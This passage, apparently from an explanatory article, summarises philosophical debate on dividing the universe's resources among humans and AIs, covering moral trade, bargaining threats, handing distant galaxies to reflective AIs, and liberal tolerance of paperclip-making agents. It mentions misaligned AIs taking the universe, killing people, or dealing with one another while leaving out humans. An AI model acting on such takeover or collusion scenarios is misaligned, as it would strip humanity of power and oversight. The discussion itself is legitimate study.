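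They therefore think it less plausible that humans would agree with one another while AIs and aliens would not. Either something leads very different minds to the same values, or nearly everyone ends up with different ones. In the first case, an AI that started with some human values and reflected well might end up with good ones, though a machine with a fixed goal of pleasure would have no reason to start reflecting. In the second case, you would also judge a future governed by other people's values to be a limited outcome.

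### Dividing the universe

People who never agree might still each get most of what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. Though he has only a small part of the world's wealth, he can buy most of the coins because their owners would rather have the money. People with different moral views can trade in the same way. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy, the utilitarians lose about one 20-billionth of what they could have had, and the majority loses almost nothing.

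People with different views can also share the same resources in some cases. Hedonists want bliss and others want wisdom, so they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. If each side thought such beings were 90% as good as its own ideal, each would get 90% of the value of its ideal future, compared with 50% if they split the galaxies equally.

Trade does less for people who all want as many galaxies as possible for very specific and incompatible purposes, such as Carlsmith's hypothetical factions, who want slightly different kinds of hedonium. A hundred equal factions that thought one another's projects worthless could do no better than take a hundredth of the universe each. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that superficially similar groups may have the least to gain from trade. For example, two people who worship different gods can't honour both with one act of worship, but either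 could make a deal with an environmentalist.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless he gives her resources. On a view that limits the value of good and bad things separately, a mostly great future can contain no more than about one bad star system in 10²², so carrying out even a few such threats may rule it out. MacAskill and Moorhouse think preventing such threats is worth large sacrifices. The possibility of trade still makes them more hopeful. Arguments like these raised MacAskill's estimate of the future's value, given survival, from under 1% of what it could be to his current 5–10%.

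In 2026, Bentham's Bulldog, then a visiting scholar at Forethought, proposed a similar division. Humans would keep control of the solar system and a large slice of other resources, and AIs that reflect on morality would decide what to do with the rest. Common-sense morality is mostly about what happens near Earth, and distant galaxies take so long to reach that people who don't care about the far future have little use for them. The AIs would pursue objective moral truths if there are any. Otherwise they would look for a compromise, giving each moral theory seats in an imaginary parliament according to how many people would accept it after reflection.

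Bentham's Bulldog guesses that even a good compromise would be worth less than 10% of the best world, and that a world nobody steered would be worth less than 10% of the compromise. Handing major decisions to AIs is therefore high-stakes, and the AIs should first do well with smaller decisions, such as running a company.

This future could be laid out much like Yudkowsky and Soares's terrarium, with humans around one star and AIs nearly everywhere else. On a linear view, its value depends almost entirely on what the AIs do with the other stars. People who accept the deal could end up objecting to what the AIs do there. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best use of space might be to create vast numbers of lives barely worth living, and that this might horrify most people. The plan also needs AIs that are already aligned, so it can't rescue a failed attempt at alignment.

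An AI with a small-share goal might satisfy many moral views if it really left people the solar system, since several of those views require so little. But people couldn't bargain for that share once a single superintelligence held all the power. MacAskill and Moorhouse list concentrated power among the main obstacles to compromise. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky as expecting powerful AIs to make deals with one another and leave out humans, who have nothing to offer.

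### Doing without a single optimiser

Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from the question's premise that an agent becomes dictator of the universe and optimises it as hard as possible. Almost anyone would be frightening in that role. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because nobody is strong enough to impose theirs on everyone else. A commenter on *An Even Deeper Atheism* makes the related point that each new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few of us would be better off if the world had 800 million people instead of eight billion.

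A balance of power is not enough by itself, because the powerful agents may be AIs that want staples, thumbtacks and paperclips. The result may be a little more varied than paperclips alone, but all the humans may still be dead. Carlsmith concludes that agents with good values need enough power to protect those values, though they need not rule everything.

They also need some restraint. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, argues that human ethics gives some weight to what other agents want, even when their aims seem pointless, as well as to which patterns of matter are best. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose one oddity is that they spend their own money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. A utilitarian might wish they would spend the money on something better, but a liberal society would leave them alone. Carlsmith thinks that someone who woke up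 in a peaceful alien civilisation that made paperclips and caused no suffering should probably leave most of it as it was.

Carlsmith uses this to separate two fears about AI. One is that it will kill people and take what is theirs, which nearly every human tradition condemns. The other is that it will end up with most of the universe and waste it. If it does this without killing or stealing, liberal principles give much less reason to object, although on a linear view the waste would account for almost all the lost value. Carlsmith stresses that he isn't predicting that misaligned AIs would behave like his paperclip collectors.

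Leaving others to do as they like with what is theirs also assumes that we know what belongs to whom, and nobody yet owns the other galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider letting whoever reaches a galaxy first keep it, which could leave a few owners with nearly everything. They also consider giving everyone alive an equal share, which could leave much of the universe with people who have no use for it. They expect the result to be a catastrophe according to some moral views, whatever rule is chosen.
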